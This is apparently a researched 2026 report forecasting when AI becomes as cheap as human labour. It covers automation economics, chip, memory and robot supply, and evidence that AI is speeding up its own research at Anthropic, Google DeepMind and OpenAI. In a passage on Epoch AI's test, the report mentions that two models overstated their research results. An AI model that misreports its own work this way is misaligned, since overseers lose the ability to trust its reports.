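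Li and colleagues applied their model to 420 visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading scans, and asked 3,778 people familiar with the work how accurate it must be. For companies acting alone, it was worth automating work that accounted for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. The share was much larger when one system could serve the whole economy.

They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest outcome in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. This is convincing for systems that each company must build or adapt for itself, but less so for general AI, which a few developers would train once and sell to everyone. The conclusion also assumes that the cost of accuracy stays fixed. If that cost keeps falling, the best share of work to automate keeps rising.

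### How these limits lead to a modest forecast

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same kind of work, became the basis for one of the best-known sceptical forecasts. It compared the cost of building and running a vision system with the wages the system would save. In its example, a bakery's five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating this would save $14,000 a year, but the study's standard system costs $1.8 million to set up and $243,000 a year to maintain.

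In American businesses outside farming, the vision tasks worth automating at the costs of the time made up only 23% of the pay for all vision tasks. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* compares this with the 80% of vision tasks that could technically be automated, and attributes the difference to the cost of adapting AI to each business.

The economist Daron Acemoglu used the 23% in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to estimate AI's effect on the economy over ten years. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of work and assumed that 23% of this would be worth automating, which gives 4.6%. He then multiplied by the average saving on those tasks:

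**gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving**

The result is a gain in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) of at most 0.66% over the whole decade. That implies an average saving of about 14% on the affected tasks. If the forecast is right, general AI is more than ten years away from cost parity, because it would affect nearly all tasks.

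The weakest input is the 23%. It describes custom-built vision systems at about 2023 prices, but Acemoglu applies it to all kinds of AI for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues calculated that the share would pass half by 2026 if system costs fell 50% a year, but would still be below half in 2042 if costs fell only 10% a year. They also thought that language models need less adapting than vision models because they carry over better from one use to another.

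*Contra Acemoglu on AI* also argues that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could change it. The formula counts only savings on existing tasks, so an AI that invented a better battery would add nothing to the forecast beyond the researchers' time it saved.

Computing has also become cheaper since 2023, but its cost has less influence on Svanberg and colleagues' result than engineering, data and the accuracy required. More importantly, companies can now buy access to a general model instead of building a system. Two of the study's other scenarios come closer to this. If data and computing are free and a small engineering team is enough, the vision tasks worth automating account for 49% of the pay for all vision tasks. If one system serves the whole economy, the share is 88%.

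The table applies Acemoglu's formula to these shares. The last row also raises the share of tasks that AI could affect to 50%, which Svanberg and colleagues cite as the share that language models could at least partly automate. The 50% saving in the final column is only an illustration.

| Tasks AI could affect | Share worth automating | Tasks affected | Productivity gain at a 14% saving | Productivity gain at a 50% saving |
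|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 49% | 9.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 88% | 17.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 88% | 44% | 6.3% | 22% |

The formula is an approximation for small changes, so the 22% is only a rough estimate. But the range shows that the modest forecast comes from its inputs, not the method. Reaching the higher figures could take more than ten years, since companies would still have to connect AI to their records and change how they work. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) adds to Acemoglu's framework an adoption timetable based on how earlier technologies spread, and warns that data on AI's first effects are still limited.

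## Whether enough chips and robots can be built

AI can cost an employer less than a person for one more hour of work even when there are too few chips for it to take over most work. Parity across an economy also requires enough chips, memory and electricity to do the work in bulk and, for manual work, enough robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 by multiplying the chances of a series of conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the ones before it held. They gave a 60% chance that good, cheap robots would exist in sufficient numbers by then and a 46% chance that chip and power production would grow enough.

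### How scarce chips keep the price high

Suppose an hour of AI work costs $2 to supply and replaces an hour of human work that costs $40. There are enough chips to run 10 million agents, but employers want 100 million. An employer who can't get an agent has to pay a person $40 an hour, so employers will bid almost that much for an agent. The price settles just below $40, and whoever owns the chips keeps nearly $38 of it. Only a tenth of the work moves to AI, and the employers save almost nothing.

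The price can fall towards $2 only when supply catches up with demand. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the number of agents grew at that rate and demand stayed the same, supply would catch up in two and a half years.

In this example, scarcity does not delay the date when one more hour of AI work costs no more than an hour of human work, because no employer would pay more for the AI than for the worker. Scarcity can delay parity when wages differ. If 20 million of the 100 million jobs cost employers $89 an hour, those employers alone want twice as many agents as exist, and they bid the price up to nearly $89. The AI is then too expensive for the $40 jobs, even though it still costs only $2 an hour to supply. A forecast based on the cost of supplying AI would therefore put parity too early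 for lower-paid work.

### How many agents the chips could run

Epoch AI's October estimate is that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on leading models at once, where an agent is one continuously running session of a model. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains the method. Epoch AI started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. Epoch AI then converted those shipments into an equivalent number of Nvidia's GB300 chips and multiplied this by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

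An agent can run all 168 hours of the week, so the agents in this estimate would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, and those agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

These totals hold only if every chip runs agents. Companies also need chips for training and research, and some chips will not yet be installed in a data centre. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, agents on leading models would work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees, so they might not match even the American knowledge workforce.

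At current prices, that 20% would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the lower revenue is matched with the lower number of agents, customers would pay about $45 for each hour an agent runs. If the higher revenue is matched with the higher number, they would pay about $18. Both prices are within the range of American labour costs, but an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

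*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, March 2026), a blog analysis, estimates that the world's computing power could support only 6.8 million digital employees, but that in writing code and documents they could match the output of 68 million to 680 million people. They would have no such advantage in work that involves clicking through ordinary desktop software, where agents need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as people.

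Another estimate counts computation instead of memory. The AI chips sold by January 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The table assumes 10^15 useful FLOP/s for each H100 and 2.5-fold growth each year.

| Computation needed per worker | Workers the chips could match in January 2026 | Years until they could match 100 million |
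|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 15 million | 2 |
| 10^16 FLOP/s | 1.5 million | 5 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 150,000 | 7 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 15,000 | 10 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 150 | 15 |

Running the machines day and night would save about a year and a half, and better algorithms would save more. But the last row requires chip production to keep growing 2.5-fold a year for 15 years, which is hard to imagine. Chip supply could therefore delay economy-wide parity by a decade or more, but only if the work needs far more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

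### Whether supply is keeping up with demand

Recent chips have improved more at running agents than their raw speed suggests. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares all the AI chips sold by the second quarter of 2026 with the total sold a year earlier, and estimates that capacity grew 4.6-fold for running agents and 2.6-fold for raw computing. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the first figure and explains the method. Li rates each chip by how many requests it can serve at once when every request already has 262,000 tokens of text in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. This measure depends as much on memory and the links between chips as on arithmetic.

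On this measure, one GB300 is equivalent to eight H200s, an earlier Nvidia chip. Li expects a smaller gain from the next generation, to about 2.2 times the GB300's performance. Growth is already slowing. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output. This casts doubt on the estimate of absolute capacity, but it affects the growth rate only if older chips fall short of their predicted output by a different proportion.

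Demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple each year.

In late 2025, chips were plentiful for chat but possibly scarce for long agent tasks, which are the ones most like a job. Nvidia's newest chips could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second in reply to short requests, but only 500 million if each request came with 128,000 tokens of input. Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. In a shortage, it expects the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones.

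Li and Bye are less sure there will be a shortage. If the leading companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, well below the $2.6 trillion or more that their capacity could earn at current prices. There would then be more agents than work for them to do, and prices would fall. Falling prices have also contributed to the tenfold growth in tokens, so that growth would probably slow if prices rose.

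### Rental prices, memory and power

Rental prices suggest that AI chips are scarce for now. According to *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026), Amazon's cloud business raised the price of reserving an H100 chip from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October 2026, and three smaller providers also raised theirs. The H100 first shipped in 2022, and a chip that old would normally be getting cheaper. Amazon's new price is more than twice the $2.50 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for large customers in 2023, though the contracts differ.

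If chip rental prices rose 15% every two months, they would be 2.3 times as high after a year. An AI price that would otherwise fall tenfold in that year would fall only about fourfold, and the drop from $1,000 to $25 an hour would take two and a half years instead of 1.6. Two months of price rises are weak evidence that rents will keep rising this fast. But better models can push rents up, because they get more valuable work out of the same chip. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argues in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that an H100 chip is worth more now than it was three years ago.

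Memory is likely to stay scarce for some time. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and customers have already reserved all their output until 2027, according to El Español's *Las escaseces del futuro de la IA de hoy* (2026). Micron, one of the three, expects memory shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028. Agents add to the problem because they keep rereading text they have already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. On one large platform, this text makes up more than 85% of the tokens that agents use. Rereading it takes little computation, but the chips have to keep it in memory.

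People disagree about whether electricity will limit the growth of AI computing. The chips sold by January 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 while its power capacity tripled each year, so the computing it got from each watt rose by only about a third a year. El Español's columnist writes that power plants take five to ten years to build and that some approved data centres can't open because the grid can't supply them. Patel does not expect power to hold back the United States, and thinks the main limit by 2030 will be the supply of the most advanced chip-printing machines, which ASML makes. Rental prices don't show whether chips or power are scarcer, because an H100 that is already running has a power supply, and it gains value when either is short.

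High rents also encourage companies to build more. Five large technology companies spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect spending of well over $1 trillion in 2027. Memory factories and ASML's machines take time to build even with ample money, but spending on this scale makes it unlikely that supply will stay limited to today's level for a decade.

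### Why human cost is a moving target

So far the human side of the comparison has been a fixed wage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in an economy where AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, the wage of a worker who competes with it approaches this level:

**wage = computation needed to replace the worker × what a unit of computation earns elsewhere**

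A person who does a task frees the chips that would otherwise have done it. Employers will pay that person as much as those chips can earn in other work, but no more. If replacing a worker takes eight chips and each could earn $5 an hour elsewhere, the wage settles at $40 an hour. If each chip could earn only $2, the wage drops to $16.

AI and people end up costing the same for such work because the wage moves to match the price of AI. A forecaster who compares AI with wages at the time could therefore date parity years after AI became cheaper than the workers of 2026. A parity date needs a fixed reference, such as the average of $46.89 an hour in June 2026.

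Wages can also rise before they fall. When AI makes most things cheap, people who do the essential work that remains become more valuable. If the price of an hour of human nursing rose from $50 to $200, an AI nurse that cost $150 an hour would become cheaper than a human without any fall in its own price.

Restrepo also proves that total wages would not fall below their level before general AI, because workers could always set up their own economy without AI and earn what they earned before. Particular groups of workers could still lose. The result holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the AI economy bought up the land or energy that workers needed, they could end up worse off, although Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both.

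For some work, AI might never become as cheap as human labour. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and gives hospitality and the arts as possible examples. So many people may move into such work that their wages stay below the cost of the computation that would replace them. People would then be cheaper than AI even if AI could do the work for less than people charge today. In that case, AI would never meet a definition that requires it to be cheaper than people at every task.

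Once AI can do a task, how soon it costs no more than human labour depends on whether computing power is scarce. When computing power is plentiful, employers automate the task as soon as AI can do it, and wages drop suddenly for people who have no other task to move to. When it is scarce, employers can't fully automate the task until enough chips have accumulated, and wages adjust gradually. The present is a mixture. High chip rental prices suggest a shortage of chips for the work AI can already do, while Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work show that AI is not yet good enough for many tasks.

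### Physical work and Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that computers easily do things people find hard, such as arithmetic and logic, but have difficulty with things people find easy, such as seeing, walking and picking things up. People do these things without noticing how much the brain is computing because evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years.

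Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates that skilled movement and navigation require 10^15 to 10^18 FLOP/s, several orders of magnitude more than a language model needs for reasoning. At 2023 prices, that much computing costs between $2.50 and $2,500 an hour, excluding the cost of the robot's body.

Bara then splits the work in Restrepo's model into cognitive and physical tasks. If the world's computing power has an upper limit and an essential physical task needs more than that, people keep doing at least part of the task. If AI can never do the task, people can keep a constant share of all income, even as computing power grows without limit. Their wages then rise with the economy instead of settling at the price of chips.

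Bara illustrates this with an economy in which AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92 years. Both dates are too late because Bara's starting figure of 10^22 operations a year is actually an estimate of how many operations the world's AI chips can do in a second. With the correct figure and Bara's other assumptions, the chips could do all the cognitive work at the start and all the physical work after about six years.

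The example also has only about 500,000 workers in each kind of work, and its computing power grows just 22% a year. With 100 million physical workers, the wait would be 32 years at that growth rate and seven years if computing power grew 2.5-fold a year. The general result still holds after the correction, but only if there is an essential task that AI can never do or never get enough computing power for. Moravec's paradox implies only that such tasks are expensive.

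### What an hour of robot work costs

A robot adds the cost of its body and of the people who look after it:

**cost per robot hour = (purchase price + repairs) / working hours in its lifetime + computing + human help**

A robot body that costs $50,000 including repairs and works 2,000 hours a year for five years costs $5 an hour. If a person paid $40 an hour has to step in for six minutes of every hour, that adds $4 an hour. If the robot needs help half the time, the help adds $20 an hour. Halving the price of the robot would save only $2.50 an hour, so reliability matters more than the purchase price for a robot like this.

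Robot bodies can become cheap quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers sell four-legged robots for as little as $1,600, having undercut the American company Boston Dynamics by more than 90%. Customers use these robots mainly for inspection and security. Humanoid robots could in principle take over a much wider range of jobs, but most can't do much useful work yet, and customers buy them largely for research and marketing. In most manual jobs, robots therefore still can't do an hour of acceptable work at any price.

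### How quickly companies could build robots

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend because it starts from such a small base. Instead, they ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand jumped at the end of 2027.

A new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant can take less than a year. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a limb. A humanoid needs about six of one type, and the world makes about three million of those a year, which limits production to roughly 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands as dexterous as those Tesla is developing could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But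 reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, so their suppliers can expand.

Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly be building 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible but think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

Billions of people do physical work. If each robot worked day and night and did the work of four full-time workers, replacing a billion workers would take 250 million robots. The table shows when the world would have that many, depending on how fast production grows after 2030. The figures don't account for robots wearing out.

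| Output at the end of 2030 | Doubles every two years | Doubles every year | Doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million a year | Late 2041 | Mid-2037 | Late 2034 |
| 10 million a year | Mid-2037 | Early 2035 | Mid-2033 |

Including manual work can therefore delay the forecast date of economy-wide parity by about six to fourteen years, even if robots become capable at the end of 2027. If they become capable later, parity would come correspondingly later. Parity for one more hour of manual work could come much sooner, once a single reliable robot costs less to run than a worker. But buyers would bid up the price of the first robots, as they do with chips. A robot that replaces four workers at $30 an hour saves $240,000 a year, so while robots are scarce a manufacturer could charge several times the $50,000 in the example. The best-paid manual jobs would then reach parity first.

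The robots would also need chips. 250 million robots would need about 17 times the computing power of all the AI chips sold by January 2026 if each robot needed 10^15 FLOP/s, and about 1,700 times if each needed 10^17 FLOP/s.

People who expect general AI soon can reply that these estimates assume human engineers. If AI can do office work cheaply before it can do physical work, companies could use millions of AI engineers to design simpler robots, write better control software and plan factories. Crox relies on a similar argument when he treats automating research as the decisive step. Better software can already make up for simple hardware. The company Physical Intelligence has used it to do precise tasks with basic grippers, and robots with simpler hands need fewer reducers.

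This help would move the forecast to the right in the table. Starting from 2 million robots a year, doubling output every year instead of every two years saves more than four years, and doubling it every six months saves almost three more. American output of synthetic rubber grew slightly faster than that during the Second World War, rising 4.65-fold a year, or doubling about every five and a half months. But building that industry from almost nothing took four years, even with the government paying.

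AI engineers could speed up design more easily than constructing a building, installing its machines and getting them working. Robots that could do those jobs would remove more of the delay, but manufacturers would first have to build many of them by existing methods.

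## Whether AI will speed up its own development

AI systems could also help develop AI itself. Most of the forecasts described so far assume that algorithms will keep improving at about the rate human researchers have managed. If AI does a growing share of that research, algorithms will improve faster, and every forecast date that depends on them will be earlier. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, because each system helps to build a better one.

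### Three premises and a twenty-year forecast

The argument depends on three premises:

1. AI can do AI research, which means choosing what to study as well as writing the code.
2. More research effort still produces better and cheaper models, even though good ideas get harder to find.
3. Limits on chips, experiments and data do not cancel the gain. A researcher who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish.

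Suppose general AI is 20 years away at the pace of progress before AI began to help. If progress is now s times as fast as it was then, and its pace doubles every d years, the wait is:

**years to wait = d × log₂(1 + 0.69 × 20 / (s × d))**

| Pace of progress now | How the pace changes | Years to general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | Stays constant | 20 |
| Twice as fast | Stays constant | 10 |
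| Same as before | Doubles every three years | 7.5 |
| Twice as fast | Doubles every three years | 5.2 |
| Twice as fast | Doubles every year | 3 |

A forecaster who thinks the pace has already doubled, and will double again every three years, should replace a twenty-year forecast with a five-year one. If the pace doubles only once and then stays constant, the forecast should be ten years.

Faster research would also shorten the delay between the capability date and the parity date. Better algorithms alone have cut the price of a given ability about threefold a year. At that rate, an AI that costs $1,000 an hour would cost $25 after 3.4 years. At twice that pace, the price would fall ninefold a year and the delay would be 1.7 years. But if a twenty-year forecast includes ten years for building chip factories and robots, better algorithms would shorten only the other ten.

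### How much AI must help to double the pace

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra explains why in three steps:

1. AI research improves algorithms, but effective compute also depends on how much computation companies use for training. If algorithms account for half of its growth, they must improve three times as fast for the total to grow twice as fast. If they account for two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for two to three times.
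2. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, and the computing grows no faster than before, then making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes the square of that in labour, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the doubled pace takes perhaps ten times as much labour.

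The tenfold figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. On these numbers, limits on chips and ideas offset most, but not all, of AI's help.

They also make each further doubling harder. Under Cotra's assumptions, progress at four times the old pace would take 30 to 49 times as much labour, even before allowing for ideas becoming scarcer. A company could not hire that many researchers, but it might be able to run that many AI agents.

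The process would sustain itself, without more people or chips, if each round of improvement led to another at least as large. If each round led to another only a fifth as large, the total gain would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 times the original improvement. Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. But Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, warn that the debate relies on shakier data than most people realise, which they think experiments would be the best way to improve.

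### Two models of the feedback

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, models this feedback in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In the model, AI first speeds up coding, which lets researchers run more experiments. It then gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both improvements make algorithms more efficient, which raises effective compute and further improves AI's coding and research taste. A limited supply of chips and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slow the loop.

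The model depends on an estimate of how capable AI must be to take over coding. It originally used METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough. The AI Futures Project now prefers coding uplift, which is how many times as fast engineers work with AI as without it. The project estimates how quickly the extra speed, uplift minus one, doubles. If engineers work three times as fast with AI, the extra speed is two. Doubling that to four would make them five times as fast.

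METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters instead of 33 and criticises the larger model for depending too much on time horizons. One parameter in the larger model, which sets whether those horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the simpler model, if AI does 90% of research tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10%, so each researcher counts as ten, or as a hundred if AI does 99%. The extra labour improves algorithms, and better algorithms raise the share of tasks that AI can do.

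The two models forecast different milestones, and none of these includes a price per hour:

| Milestone | What must be true | Cost condition | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Only that the company prefers the AI | Mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo's median in April 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI | Only that the company prefers the AI | During 2027 |
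| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | None | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| METR's research automation | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development | None | Late 2032 |

The dates for the superhuman researcher and the top-expert-dominating AI come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which assumes no deliberate slowdown.

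An AI company might prefer to use AI systems as researchers even at a price far too high for most employers. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Over a full year that would come to about $880,000, almost four times what a senior software engineer costs.

Much of this spending pays for several agents running at once. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent time per calendar day. If the median researcher also ran that much, and a working day is eight hours, an hour of agent time cost about $53, close to the average cost of an hour of American private-sector labour. However, an agent and a worker may not get the same amount of work done in an hour.

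### Evidence from inside the AI companies

METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. They attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

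The main evidence that METR could publish is a combined score from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The earlier scores may have understated what Anthropic's models could do, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

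METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It also saw no shortage of chips, data or ideas that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of these limits changed several times as it learned more. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and does little research by itself. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding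 up research.

Google DeepMind's report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, published in October 2026, found no significant speed-up in the company's own research. The report uses an index based on 92 tests. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, the index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference could be due to chance. Argon itself scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

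The result does not rule out a modest speed-up, since 1.3 is also the bottom of the range METR considers plausible for Anthropic. Google DeepMind's figures on who does the work are more informative. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of changes that staff handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. At that rate, about 0.9 percentage points a month, it would reach 100% in about eight years, although such shares often rise faster in the middle of a transition.

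Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. AI's contribution may have grown since the report, or he may have been describing help the index is too imprecise to detect. The report is better evidence of the size of the effect because it includes measurements.

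OpenAI's figures are also mixed. In October, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run but only 25% of those to write code for running models. Infobae adds that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegated.

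These rates are much lower than the 80% success rate that the best models had reached by spring 2026 on METR's software tasks of about three hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on such tests exaggerate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. METR's estimate for Anthropic has a similar weakness because it describes progress on well-specified tasks.

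### Whether AI can supply the ideas

At OpenAI, people still came up with most of the important ideas. The researchers on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

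In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task. When METR measured the expenditure horizon, its agents similarly ran out of new ideas before they had spent their budget.

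*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a different kind of test, in which agents worked on two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are too few to give a failure rate, but like Epoch AI's result, they show that AI is better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing.

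AI's results in mathematics in 2026 show that it can produce original ideas of the highest quality. They include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A mathematician contributed to it, but such a proof takes much more than carefully carrying out someone else's plan. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, cites this progress as a major reason to expect AI research to speed up too.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can quickly check every step of a proof and the AI can try again at once. AI research has some of this advantage, since a training run produces a score. But trying an idea at full scale can take weeks and a large share of a company's chips, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* finds the same difference within software, where AI does well when it can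 improve a program in many small steps and less well when the work needs clever ideas.

AI may not need good research taste to speed up research considerably. If it makes each experiment quicker to write and run, people can test more of their own ideas. But as AI takes over more of the other work, choosing ideas takes up a larger share of the remaining time. If choosing ideas took a tenth of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, researchers would work only ten times as fast. That is about the uplift Cotra estimates for Anthropic today, so a much larger uplift would probably require AI to help with ideas too. To track such limits, Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each.

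### How forecasters have changed their dates

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly, mostly because of new evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development. The model it published in December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

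METR's report on Anthropic then caused a larger change. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, everyone who contributed to the new forecast expected one in 2027. Even their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast by then.

They updated their forecast by keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. The median date in those runs was February 2027. This date is fragile because it comes from a small set of runs that they had recently thought very unlikely. The median is later if the runs must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly leave out any further speed-up from automation, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

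Mowshowitz has long expected rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warns that some people are overreacting to METR's report, since small changes in the assumed growth rate can change the predicted date a lot.

Dwarkesh Patel made a similar change. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a video essay on 13 November, Patel said AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (The Long Game, *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*).

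The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median forecast of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has long argued that algorithms improve only as fast as researchers get more computing power for experiments, so extra AI researchers would soon run short of chips.

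In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. They also expect how quickly people and organisations change to determine when AI affects the economy.

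| Forecaster | Forecast | View of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI will soon do the research, and chips will not slow it enough to prevent rapid gains |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | AI research will speed up as mathematics did |
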